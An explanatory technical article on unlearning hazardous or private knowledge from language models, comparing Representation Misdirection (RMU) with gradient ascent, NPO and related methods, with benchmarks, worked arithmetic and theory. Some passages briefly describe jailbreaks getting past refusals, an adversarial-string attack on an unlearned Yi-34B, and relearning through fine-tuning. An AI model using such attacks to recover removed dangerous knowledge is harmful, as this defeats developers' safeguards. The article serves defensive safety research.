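# Unlearning by random activation targets: how well Representation Misdirection preserves a language model's general abilities compared with gradient ascent and its variants

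## What unlearning tries to do and how its side effects are measured

Machine unlearning means training a finished model a little further so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. In a large language model, the unwanted knowledge might be somebody's home address, the text of a copyrighted novel, or laboratory know-how that would help a person build a biological weapon. It is hard to remove this knowledge without making the model worse at everything else, and researchers disagree about which methods do that best. One group of methods lowers the probability that the model assigns to the unwanted text. Another method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), disturbs the model's internal signals while it processes such text. The argument for RMU is that it does less harm to general utility, meaning the model's ability to do ordinary tasks after unlearning.

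### Why not simply retrain

In principle, developers could cleanly remove the influence of unwanted documents by deleting them from the training data and retraining the model from scratch. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) treats that retrained model as the ideal, so a well-unlearned model should behave as if it had never been trained on the documents. But retraining a large model for every deletion request costs far too much, and laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act give people a right to make such requests.

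The motive for unlearning dangerous knowledge is a bit different. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), who introduced RMU in *The WMDP Benchmark*, describe weaknesses in two other remedies. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful questions, but users can get past refusals with adversarial prompts, or jailbreaks. Developers can also filter the training data, but a customer who is allowed to fine-tune the model (train it further) may put the information back. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can run unlearning after any such fine-tuning, so that a jailbroken model has little dangerous knowledge left to reveal. This argument doesn't apply to models whose weights anyone can download, because whoever downloads them can train the knowledge back in.

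The two motives lead to two standards of success. When the aim is to erase particular documents, researchers can sometimes train a small model without them and use it as the target. Nobody has a version of a commercial model trained without any virology, so for hazardous knowledge the usual target is that the model answers questions no better than random guessing.

### The common form: a forget loss plus a retain loss

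A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new vector (a long list of numbers) for it, called the token's activation at that layer. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

Training adjusts a model's weights, a set of numbers written θ, to reduce the prediction loss, which measures how bad a prediction was. This loss is −log p_θ(y|x), where p_θ(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to text y after prompt x. A correct token with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which a small change in the weights raises it fastest, so ordinary training takes many small steps in the opposite direction.

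Most unlearning methods fit one template, which Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write in essentially this form:

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{forget}}(\theta; D_f) + \alpha \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta; D_r)$$

Here D_f is the forget set, the text or questions whose content the model should lose. D_r is the retain set, text used to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour during unlearning. The retain weight α sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. Methods differ in what they use for the two terms.

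Gradient ascent (GA) is the oldest and simplest choice. It has no retain term at all:

$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log p_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

Minimising this quantity makes the forget text less and less probable, which is ordinary training run backwards.

Gradient difference (GradDiff) adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$L_{\text{GradDiff}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log p_\theta(y|x)\right] - \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left[\log p_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

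The model unlearns one body of text while it goes on learning another.

Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed as a repair of GA, compares the current probability of the forget text with p_0, its probability in the original model:

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_0(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

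NPO lowers a text's probability less forcefully as that probability falls below its value before unlearning. The positive number β controls this weakening, and NPO approaches plain gradient ascent as β approaches zero.

Researchers often add a retain term to GA and NPO too. It can be the one from GradDiff or a KL divergence penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on retain text. SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO, drops the comparison with the original model and divides the log-probability by the length of the answer.

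RMU computes its loss from the model's activations, not its output probabilities. The forget term pulls activations on forget text, at one chosen layer, toward a fixed random vector, and the retain term keeps activations on retain text near their original values.

All the methods above, including RMU, follow gradients. When people contrast RMU with "gradient-based" unlearning, as they often do, they mean methods whose forget term acts on the output loss, so "output-loss methods" is a less confusing name for GA, GradDiff, NPO and their variants. Fan and colleagues call this family divergence-driven optimisation and put RMU in a second family, representation misalignment. Their third family trains the model to answer forget-set questions with something like "I don't know".

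### What each test can and cannot show

The usual measure of hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li and colleagues published together with RMU. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemical security. Each has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions to test knowledge closely related to dangerous information, because publishing the dangerous information itself would defeat the benchmark's purpose. The forget set consists of research papers for biology and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub for cybersecurity. The test questions are not used in training, so a low score means that forgetting has generalized from these texts to questions about them.

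WMDP measures removal but not utility. A model that has lost only its knowledge of virology scores about 25%, the same as a model that can no longer understand text, so researchers always pair WMDP with a measure of utility.

Unlearning papers most often use MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), their standard measure of world knowledge. It consists of four-option questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects. Some of these, such as virology and computer security, are close to the WMDP topics. Scores on those subjects indicate forget-adjacent utility, which is performance on harmless questions close to the removed knowledge. But the overall average can hide a large loss in one subject. If one subject fell by 28 points and the rest stayed the same, an equally weighted average would drop by only about half a point.

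MMLU has a second blind spot, and I think it matters more than the first.

In the usual MMLU set-up, a program takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model scores highest as its answer, so the model doesn't write any text. A model that can no longer produce a coherent sentence may still score the correct letter highest, and MMLU would then show no damage. TruthfulQA has the same limitation when researchers run it as multiple choice, as Fan and colleagues do. Its questions tend to elicit popular misconceptions, so it measures whether a model avoids repeating them, which is only loosely related to how much the model knows.

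Free-form tests cover that gap. MT-Bench poses open-ended requests over several turns, and a stronger model, GPT-4 in Li and colleagues' work, grades the replies out of ten. A collapse into gibberish clearly lowers the grade, but small differences depend on the grader's biases, and a fluent reply with a wrong fact can still score well. In AlpacaEval, a judge model compares each reply with a reference reply, and the score is the share of wins. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) uses 100 AlpacaEval prompts as its utility measure. With 100 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near one half is about five percentage points, so a gap of a few points between two methods could easily be due to chance.

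IFEval and GSM8K can be scored without a judge. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. It doesn't test knowledge, so a reply can pass even if its facts are wrong. GSM8K contains school-level arithmetic word problems, and the model has to write out a solution and reach the right number. One mistake in the solution makes the answer wrong, so GSM8K is probably sensitive to diffuse damage, but we can't tell from a low score alone whether the model lost its ability to do arithmetic or to write fluently.

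The two remaining benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, address privacy and copyright. With these, researchers first fine-tune a model on the material, then try to remove part of it. TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) has 20 question-and-answer pairs for each of 200 invented authors, and the standard tasks are to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Since the authors are invented, a model can learn about them only from this material. Researchers can also train a comparison model on the remaining authors alone. TOFU's "forget quality" is the p-value of a statistical test comparing the unlearned model with that retrained one, and Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

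*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) describes TOFU's utility score as the harmonic mean of nine numbers. These come from three metrics (the probability of the right answer, word overlap with the reference answer, and preference for a true answer over a similar false one), each measured on the retain set, on real authors and on general facts about the world. Low values pull a harmonic mean down more than an ordinary average, so the score is good at catching a collapse in a single number. Eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 give 0.48, where an ordinary average would give 0.81.

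TOFU's utility score is awkward for comparing RMU with other methods because a third of its nine numbers come from the retain set, and GradDiff-style methods train directly on retain-set answers. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) found that some methods, including NPO with such training, score above the original model on TOFU utility for this reason. RMU's retain term only keeps activations close to their original values, so RMU is unlikely to gain in the same way.

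MUSE uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It tests whether the model still recites the removed text, whether it still answers questions about it, and whether an outsider could tell that the text was in the training data. It measures utility with questions about other text of the same sort, so a good score shows that the model kept the neighbouring articles or books, but the questions do not test its reasoning or conversation. Adding a general test to TOFU or MUSE helps little, because the preparatory fine-tuning already weakens the model before unlearning starts. Fan and colleagues ran IFEval before and after this fine-tuning for TOFU and MUSE-News and saw substantial drops.

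### Matched forgetting

None of these utility scores means much alone. Take an invented case, with two methods and one original model:

| | Hazardous questions answered correctly | General questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65% | 60% |
| Method A, gentle setting | 58% | 59% |
| Method B | 30% | 55% |
| Method A, strong setting | 30% | 41% |

B preserves general knowledge better than A when both remove the same amount of hazardous knowledge. Turning A up until it removes as much as B lowers general knowledge by 19 points, compared with 5 for B. Publishing only the second and third rows would suggest the opposite, because A scores 59% on general knowledge there and B scores 55%. But at those settings, A removed only 7 of the 40 points by which the original model beat guessing on hazardous questions, while B removed 35. A utility score alone is therefore not enough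 to compare methods, since leaving the model unchanged would give the highest score, 60%.

In the comparison by Dorna and colleagues on TOFU, the model before unlearning scores 1.00 on utility and 0.00 on forgetting. At the opposite extreme, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "I don't know" to everything, which in a sense forgets perfectly but is just as useless. Every method can be tuned to move between these extremes. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, raising the learning rate (the size of each training step) generally lowers accuracy on the forget set but also destroys utility. A published utility score therefore depends partly on the method and partly on the settings chosen for it.

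The remedy is matched forgetting, which means comparing the utility of two methods only at settings where both have removed the same amount. Shkabrii and colleagues applied this most extensively, running about 2,400 settings across seven methods and eight benchmarks, which took roughly 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. For each method, they plotted a frontier showing the best utility at each level of forgetting. They summarised the frontier by the area under it, which equals 1 if a method reaches the forgetting target with no loss of utility. They counted any utility above the original model's as 100%, which removes the TOFU bonus.

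Often one unlearning method removes more and another retains more, so neither is plainly better. To compare such methods, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, equalise retention and then compare removal. They blend the weights of the original and unlearned models, using the largest share of the unlearned model that still keeps a set fraction of the original retention score. *GRU* (2025) applies the same procedure to GA and NPO with thresholds such as 85%, 90% and 95%. Wang and colleagues prefer blending to tuning each method's settings because blending takes little compute and has a smooth effect, whereas small changes to settings can change the results a lot. The drawback is that the blend is a model no method produced. If blending weakens one method's changes more than another's, that method will look worse at removal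 for a reason that has little to do with how it performs at full strength.

Matching methods on forgetting also depends on how forgetting is measured. Two models can both score 25% on WMDP and still reveal different amounts of the removed knowledge when they answer in their own words, as Fan and colleagues found for NPO and RMU. Once multiple-choice accuracy has fallen to chance, further training can keep damaging the model without visibly changing the forgetting score, so a method that was trained too long gets compared with one that stopped in time. Dorna and colleagues warn that the ranking of methods can also change with the choice of which trained version to report and the formula that combines the scores. Reporting full frontiers avoids much of this but takes a lot of compute, and most published comparisons show a single setting per method.

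## How Representation Misdirection works, step by step

RMU's forget loss and retain loss both measure distances between activations. To compute them, Li and colleagues keep two copies of the model in memory. One copy is frozen (its weights never change) and supplies the original activations for comparison. Training changes the other, which becomes the unlearned model.

### The algorithm

Let h_θ(t) be the activation of token t at a chosen layer ℓ in the copy under training, and h_0(t) the activation of the same token at the same layer in the frozen copy. The procedure is then:

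1. Before training, draw a vector with as many entries as an activation has, each a random number from 0 up to 1. Divide the vector by its own length. The result, u, has length 1 and stays fixed for the whole run.
2. Run a batch of forget text through the trained copy as far as layer ℓ, and compute how far each token's activation is from c·u, where c is the steering coefficient.
3. Run a batch of retain text through both copies as far as layer ℓ, and compute how far each token's activation in the trained copy is from its activation in the frozen copy.
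4. Add the two losses, weighting the second by α, and take one gradient step that changes only the weights in layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ.
5. Repeat, alternating between the biology and cybersecurity forget sets.

In symbols, with |x| for the number of tokens in a passage x, the losses are

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u\rVert^2\right]$$

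$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_0(t)\rVert^2\right]$$

The double bars with the small 2 stand for squared distance, the sum of the squared differences between entries.

GA and NPO lower the probability of each next token in the forget text, while RMU's forget loss at each position does not depend on the next token.

Every entry of the direction u is positive, so two independent draws point broadly the same way. For long vectors, the cosine of the angle between them (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular) is about 0.75, because the product of two independent entries averages 1/4, the square of one entry averages 1/3, and the cosine is the ratio of the two. Rerunning RMU with a new random seed therefore turns the target by only about 41 degrees, compared with almost 90 degrees if the entries had random signs.

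Computing the loss at layer ℓ saves a lot of memory, since the layers above it don't have to run during training. Training also can't change those layers, because they don't affect the loss. Li and colleagues found that updating three layers was enough, and the memory saved let them apply unlearning to a model with 34 billion parameters. Within the three layers, they trained only the MLPs, which process each token separately, reasoning that MLPs encode the model's knowledge.

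They chose ℓ by searching from the third layer to the last. Most later work starts from their settings for Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with 32 layers. Dang, Pham and colleagues, in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, reran RMU on that model with these values:

| Setting | Value for Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|
| Layer ℓ | 7 (so training changes layers 5, 6 and 7) |
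| Steering coefficient c | 6.5 |
| Retain weight α | 1,200 |
| Gradient steps | 500 |
| Passages per batch | 4 |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 |
| Longest passage | 512 tokens for biology, 768 for cybersecurity |

Training runs for 500 steps with four passages per batch, so it uses at most 2,000 forget passages, a tiny amount of text compared with the model's original training data.

The retain set is WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues also built retain sets closer to the forget sets, using general biology papers for biology and GitHub passages on topics such as databases and operating systems for cybersecurity. They released these sets but didn't use them, because the method worked better when the retain text was clearly different from the forget text. With similar text, the model tended to relearn what it was supposed to lose. As a result, the retain loss gives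 little direct protection to knowledge of harmless biology and computing. They left chemistry out of the unlearning because they were less sure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to general capabilities.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Activations in Zephyr-7B have 4,096 entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a forget token has the activation (1, 0), the random direction is u = (0.6, 0.8), and c = 6.5. The target c·u is then (3.9, 5.2), and the squared distance to it is

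$$(1 - 3.9)^2 + (0 - 5.2)^2 = 8.41 + 27.04 = 35.45$$

The gradient of this squared distance with respect to the activation h is 2(h − c·u), or (−5.8, −10.4). *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) gives the same form, a gradient proportional to h − c·u. Training moves in the opposite direction, so both entries rise. If each step moves the activation by 0.1 times the gradient, the gap shrinks by a fifth every time:

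| Steps taken | Activation | Squared distance | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 35.45 | (−5.8, −10.4) |
| 1 | (1.58, 1.04) | 22.69 | (−4.64, −8.32) |
| 5 | (2.95, 3.50) | 3.81 | (−1.90, −3.41) |
| 10 | (3.59, 4.64) | 0.41 | (−0.62, −1.12) |
| On arrival | (3.9, 5.2) | 0 | (0, 0) |

The gradient of the forget loss shrinks as the activation approaches the target and reaches zero there. Gradient ascent has no such end point, because a log-probability can keep falling without limit.

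So far the example has moved one activation by itself, which real training can't do because it changes weights that every token passes through. To see what the retain loss is for, suppose the layer is a single 2×2 matrix that initially passes its input through unchanged. The forget token enters as (1, 0), as before. A retain token enters as (0.5, 1), so its original activation is also (0.5, 1).

At the start, the trained and frozen copies are identical, so the retain loss and its gradient are both zero, and the forget loss alone determines the first step. That step moves the forget token to (1.58, 1.04), as in the table, but it also moves the retain token from (0.5, 1) to (0.79, 1.52). The retain token moves half as far because its input has half as much of the component that makes up the forget token's input.

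The retain loss is no longer zero. The squared distance from (0.79, 1.52) back to (0.5, 1) is 0.35, and multiplying by α = 1,200 gives 425, compared with 22.69 for the forget loss, so the next step will mostly push the retain token back. Real training takes much smaller steps, so the correction starts long before a retain token has drifted this far. With α at 1,200, the pull on a retain token equals the pull on a forget token once the retain token has drifted 1/1,200 of the distance that the forget token still has to travel.

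One might think that such a heavy retain weight would prevent any forgetting. It doesn't, because in this example both losses can reach zero together. The weights

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3.9 & -1.45 \\ 5.2 & -1.60 \end{pmatrix}$$

send the forget token's input (1, 0) to the target (3.9, 5.2), and leave the retain token at (0.5, 1). This works because the two inputs point in different directions, so the weights can treat them differently.

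A token that belongs to neither set isn't protected. Suppose one enters as (0.75, 0.5), midway between the forget token and the retain token. Its activation used to be (0.75, 0.5), and with the new weights it is (2.2, 3.1), midway between the random target and the preserved activation. No loss term covered this token, so the changes made for the other two determined its new activation. Harmless text that resembles the forget set is probably affected in a similar way.

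A real layer contains more than one matrix, and the same weights have to fit thousands of different tokens. So usually neither loss reaches zero, and α determines how the remaining error is divided between them.

### Why the model can no longer use the text

The forget loss doesn't measure the model's answers, so it isn't obvious why pushing activations toward a random point should make the model fail questions about viruses. Li and colleagues' intuition is that RMU makes the activations on hazardous text longer in an early layer, and the later layers then have difficulty processing them. Those later layers were trained on activations of the usual size, and RMU doesn't retrain them to handle other sizes. In the example, the activation grew from length 1 to length 6.5. Dang and colleagues measured similar growth in practice, with early-layer activations on forget text starting out shorter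 than 6.5 and growing toward that length during unlearning.

Length can only be part of the explanation. In Zephyr-7B, as in most current models, each layer rescales its input to a standard length before processing it, which cancels much of the enlargement. But the layer then adds its output to the unscaled vector. If that vector is very long, the later layers' outputs are small beside it and may be unable to move it back toward a sensible prediction. Direction probably matters too, since c·u is unlikely to resemble an activation that ordinary text produces.

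The fixed target has another effect that doesn't depend on length. The later layers receive information about a prompt's words only through the activations at layer ℓ, so if two different forget prompts both end up at c·u, the later layers receive the same input for both. Shkabrii and colleagues illustrate this with questions about two parents' occupations. Once the activations coincide, the model must respond to both questions with the same occupation or with no answer.

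They also prove a version of this for RMU applied at the final layer. A standard measure of statistical dependence between the activations and the next token, called HSIC, can't exceed a constant times RMU's forget loss:

$$\widehat{\text{HSIC}} \le L_k^2 \, d \, \hat{p}_{\max} \, L_{\text{forget}}$$

Here d is the number of entries in an activation, p̂_max is the most common token's share of the batch, and L_k is a constant that depends on how the measure compares activations. As the forget loss goes to zero, so does the activations' dependence on the next token, and they then carry no information about it. RMU also removes every other difference between forget tokens' activations, which isn't necessary to eliminate this dependence. Shkabrii and colleagues' own method, PINT, removes only this dependence and lets the activations differ in other ways.

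In practice, the activations get close to c·u but do not match it exactly. Dang and colleagues prove that if the remaining differences are small random errors, the scores the model gives to possible next tokens also become partly random.

### CUT, the first version

Li and colleagues adopted the random vector after first trying to give the model a novice's level of knowledge. That earlier version of their method, Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), drew on representation engineering, which controls a model's behaviour by finding directions in its activations that correspond to concepts and pushing the activations along them.

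CUT started from a list of keywords for the hazardous subject. The cybersecurity list had six, including "malware analysis" and "penetration testing". For each keyword, the frozen model processed two short prompts, "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at", each followed by the keyword. Subtracting the expert activation from the novice activation gave a control vector, v, meant to represent the absence of that knowledge. At each training step, CUT picked one of these vectors at random and used the target

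$$h_0(t) + c\,v$$

for the forget text. The retain loss was the same as RMU's.

Li and colleagues used the novice-minus-expert vectors because they thought a badly chosen direction might degrade the model in unintended ways, and they expected these vectors to be more precise than a generic direction. But in a note of 23 April 2024 accompanying their code, they announced that they had replaced CUT with RMU, a simpler method that uses a random direction and performed similarly.

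Side experiments by Li and colleagues allow a rough comparison of the two versions. The team used textbooks to try to remove knowledge of physics, law or economics from Zephyr-7B while preserving its accuracy on the rest of MMLU. The table shows accuracy in per cent after unlearning. Before unlearning, the model scored 58.6% on MMLU as a whole.

| Subject removed | Removed subject, CUT | Removed subject, RMU | All of MMLU, CUT | All of MMLU, RMU |
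|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 22.2 | 27.0 | 56.6 | 57.1 |
| Law | 22.9 | 27.8 | 50.8 | 54.5 |
| Economics | 29.0 | 27.3 | 56.1 | 55.0 |

Both versions reduce accuracy on the removed subject to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. RMU keeps more general knowledge when the subject is law, and the other two differences are about a point or less. The comparison uses only one setting per version, so I wouldn't draw conclusions from any single cell, but "similar performance" seems fair.

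The evidence doesn't quite show that the novice direction did nothing, because RMU made two changes at once. It replaced the novice-minus-expert vector with a random one, and it dropped h_0(t) from the target. CUT shifted each activation from its original value, so different tokens kept different targets. RMU gives them all the same target, which may help forgetting enough to make up for a worse direction.

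A further hint that CUT never produced a novice comes from an attack by Li and colleagues on a CUT-unlearned version of Yi-34B, a larger chat model. They searched for a string of characters that would make the model answer a hazardous question. After 2,500 search steps, its reply to a question about exploiting a web browser began "It are an, and are part of the", whereas a novice would write a fluent sentence with the facts missing. The attack string was gibberish, which may have contributed, but the original Yi-34B answered fluently when attacked in the same way.

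The choice of direction can still affect what the unlearned model does. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random vector u with one that represents truthfulness. Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B became more truthful on TruthfulQA while still unlearning. So a direction that makes little difference to forgetting may change other behaviour, and RMU's general utility scores could in principle partly reflect the particular u used.

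### Variants

Later experiments often compare output-loss methods with both RMU and a related method. The table shows four related methods that come up repeatedly. In it, h_0 is the original activation on forget text, h_θ is the current activation, and β is a positive number chosen by the experimenter.

| Method | What the forget loss does | Difference from RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive RMU | Pulls h_θ toward β‖h_0‖u | The target's length depends on the original activation's length |
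| RSV (Random Steering Vector) | Pulls h_θ toward h_0 + cε, where ε is a random vector of length 1 | The target is the original activation plus random noise |
| Representation rerouting | Penalises the cosine similarity between h_θ and h_0 while it is above zero | There is no target, only a direction to avoid |
| RMU-LAT | Pulls h_θ toward c·u while an adversary disturbs the activations | Adversarial training in activation space accompanies RMU |

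Activations get longer as they pass through the model, and RMU's forget loss failed to converge in the middle and later layers of Zephyr-7B, where they are already longer than 6.5 before unlearning begins. Dang and colleagues designed Adaptive RMU to fix this. It sets the target's length to β times the activation's original length, so longer activations get longer targets. With β = 5, the value used for their main results, the activation (1, 0) in the worked example would get the target (3, 4), and one three times as long would get (9, 12). Experimenters no longer have to search for a new c at every layer, but they still have to choose β by trial and error.

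Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) proposed RSV in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*. Its target is CUT's, with a random vector in place of the novice-minus-expert one. If two forget tokens start at different points and receive the same random shift, the gap between them stays the same, so RSV doesn't collapse their individual content as RMU does. Comparing RSV with RMU therefore partly tests whether the single shared target matters.

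*Representation rerouting* had a different purpose. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced it to interrupt a model that has started to produce a harmful reply, rather than to remove a body of knowledge. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) writes the loss as

$$\alpha\,\lVert h_\theta(t_r) - h_0(t_r)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\text{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_\theta(t_f),\, h_0(t_f))\big)$$

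where t_r is a token of harmless text and t_f a token of harmful text. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The penalty therefore disappears as soon as the new activation is perpendicular to the old one, and any perpendicular or opposed direction will do.

The worked example shows how this differs from RMU. RMU's forget loss is zero when the activation reaches (3.9, 5.2), but representation rerouting would keep changing the activation because its cosine with the original (1, 0) is still 0.6. The rerouting loss is zero at (0, 3), where RMU's loss is still positive. In the circuit breaker experiments, the cosine loss was more stable than the alternatives tried. Activations on harmful text also often became much longer after training, although nothing in the loss rewards greater length. This fits Li and colleagues' intuition about length, but it could also be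 a by-product of changing the direction.

RMU-LAT adds latent adversarial training to RMU to make the unlearning harder to reverse. During training, an adversary makes the small changes to the model's internal activations that best restore the unwanted knowledge, and the weights are updated to keep RMU's loss low despite those changes. Any advantage RMU-LAT has over an output-loss method may therefore come from the adversary as much as from the random target.

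Researchers developing more recent variants have questioned whether a single random direction is good enough. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes RMU for pushing on every entry of an activation indiscriminately. Its method, SRMU, estimates which entries matter most for the forget text and concentrates the push there. It also replaces u with a vector whose entries are each randomly +1 or −1, which removes the all-positive bias.

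RMU-MCU, from *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, modifies the RMU gradient, which is h − c·u in the worked example. Activations vary a lot along a few principal directions and only slightly along the many others, which the paper calls minor components. The standard RMU gradient has a large part along the principal directions, and the paper argues that further training easily reverses changes made there. RMU-MCU therefore removes the principal part of the activation before measuring its distance to c·u, so the input-dependent part of the gradient lies only in the minor components.

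## Theory: why raising the loss spreads damage and a fixed target may not

Gradient ascent (GA) can keep lowering the probability of the forget text indefinitely, while RMU's forget loss reaches zero once the activations match their target. Existing theory explains fairly well why GA diverges, but there is much less theory on whether RMU's stopping point protects knowledge outside the forget set.

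### How hard gradient ascent pushes

To predict the next token, a language model computes one score per possible token, called a logit, and converts the logits z into probabilities. The probability of the correct token y is

$$p = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

GA minimises log p. Differentiating log p with respect to the logits gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z_k} = -p_k \;\; (k \neq y)$$

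So GA lowers the correct token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that token's probability, and raises every other token's logit in proportion to its own probability.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, object that GA reverses learning without controlling how far the model drifts from its original state. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, propose a specific reason for the drift. They write the gradient with respect to the weights as

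$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{1}{p}\, \nabla_\theta\, p$$

and call 1/p the inverse confidence. It grows as p falls, so they argue that GA concentrates on tokens the model has already largely forgotten. In their run on a TOFU task, 1/p passed 10¹⁷ at around the thirtieth step, and they hold it mainly responsible for GA's damage.

The formula is correct, but as the inverse confidence 1/p grows, the slope of p shrinks about as fast. The slope with respect to the correct token's logit is p(1 − p), so multiplying it by 1/p leaves 1 − p. At p = 0.01, the inverse confidence is 100, the slope is 0.0099 and their product is 0.99. At p = 10⁻¹⁷, the product is still just under 1. The gradient on the logit therefore stays below 1, however large the inverse confidence becomes.

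Wang and colleagues are right, though, that GA's push doesn't weaken as a token becomes less likely. A token at probability 0.01 gets about twice the push of a token at 0.5, although there is far less left to forget. Because log p has no lowest value, the push has no stopping point. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the same 1 − p and conclude that GA has no stationary point, meaning that no setting of the weights makes its gradient zero.

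The gradient with respect to the weights can still explode, because it depends on both the logit gradients above and the sensitivity of each logit to each weight, which can rise as the weights get larger. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) analyses a feedforward network under GA and concludes that its weights and gradients grow without bound. It also reports excessive weight growth under gradient difference (GradDiff) and attributes this mainly to the ascent term, so adding a retain term doesn't necessarily remove the instability.

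*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that GA can also raise the loss equally well by boosting the other tokens' logits, with little change to the correct token's logit. Once p is near zero, the upward pushes on the other logits add up to almost 1, and the most likely token gets the largest push. If three alternatives have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their pushes are the same sizes, so the most likely one increases its lead whether or not it makes sense in the sentence. This could be one reason why models trained with GA often repeat the same words, a symptom that Zhang and colleagues describe.

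### The same push under NPO and RMU

Negative preference optimization (NPO) multiplies GA's gradient by a weight:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{NPO}} = W\, \nabla_\theta \log p, \qquad W = \frac{2p^\beta}{p^\beta + p_0^\beta}$$

W is 1 when the probability p equals its original value p₀, and it approaches zero as p falls. The table uses the example of a one-token answer that had probability 0.5 before unlearning, with β = 1.

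| Current p | GA push, 1 − p | NPO weight, W | NPO push, W(1 − p) | GA loss | NPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 1.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.30 | −2.30 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −4.61 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.004 | 0.004 | −6.91 | 0.004 |

Gradient ascent (GA) and negative preference optimization (NPO) start with gradients of the same size. By the time the probability of the text being unlearned has fallen to 0.01, GA's gradient is about 25 times as large as NPO's. GA's loss keeps falling by 2.3 each time the probability drops by another factor of ten, while NPO's loss levels off at zero.

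For longer answers, p is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of twenty tokens becomes 10% less likely, the answer's probability drops to 12% of its original value. The weight then falls to 0.22 with β = 1, but only to 0.90 with β = 0.1, so NPO's protection depends a lot on β.

NPO also does not damp its updates at the start of training, because W is 1 for every text, however easy or hard it is to forget. *Simplicity Prevails* criticises NPO for this ineffective early smoothing and for distributing optimisation unevenly across texts of different difficulty.

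RMU's push also fades, as the earlier two-dimensional example showed, but it depends only on the distance between the activation and the target, not on the probability of the forget text. RMU may therefore keep pushing on text that the model can no longer predict, if the activations are still far from c·u. Yin and colleagues accordingly treat NPO's push as vanishing when a token's probability is low, and RMU's as bounded but not necessarily vanishing.

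If the push to forget fades early, some of the knowledge can remain. Yin and colleagues tested fourteen unlearning methods, including RMU, GradDiff and NPO, on TOFU with three sizes of Llama 3. At the most uncertain position in each forgotten answer, they measured how far the correct token's probability exceeded that of the most likely alternative. In 41 of 42 combinations of method and model size, this margin was still higher for the unlearned model than for a retrained model. The exception was GradDiff on the largest model, whose general utility had collapsed. Some of the utility that gentler methods preserve may reflect less forgetting, so it is important here to compare methods at matched levels of forgetting.

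### How fast the two losses drive a model away

Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem about the speed of this drift. They consider a yes-or-no classifier, logistic regression, that computes a score s for each example and assigns "yes" the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Training uses plain gradient descent on n forget examples, with step size η. After t steps, and up to constants, the distance travelled is

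$$\text{GA:}\;\; \frac{\eta\, t}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{NPO:}\;\; \sqrt{n}\,\log\left(1 + \frac{C\,\eta\, t}{n}\right)$$

GA's distance grows in proportion to the number of steps and NPO's only with its logarithm, which Zhang and colleagues describe as exponentially slower.

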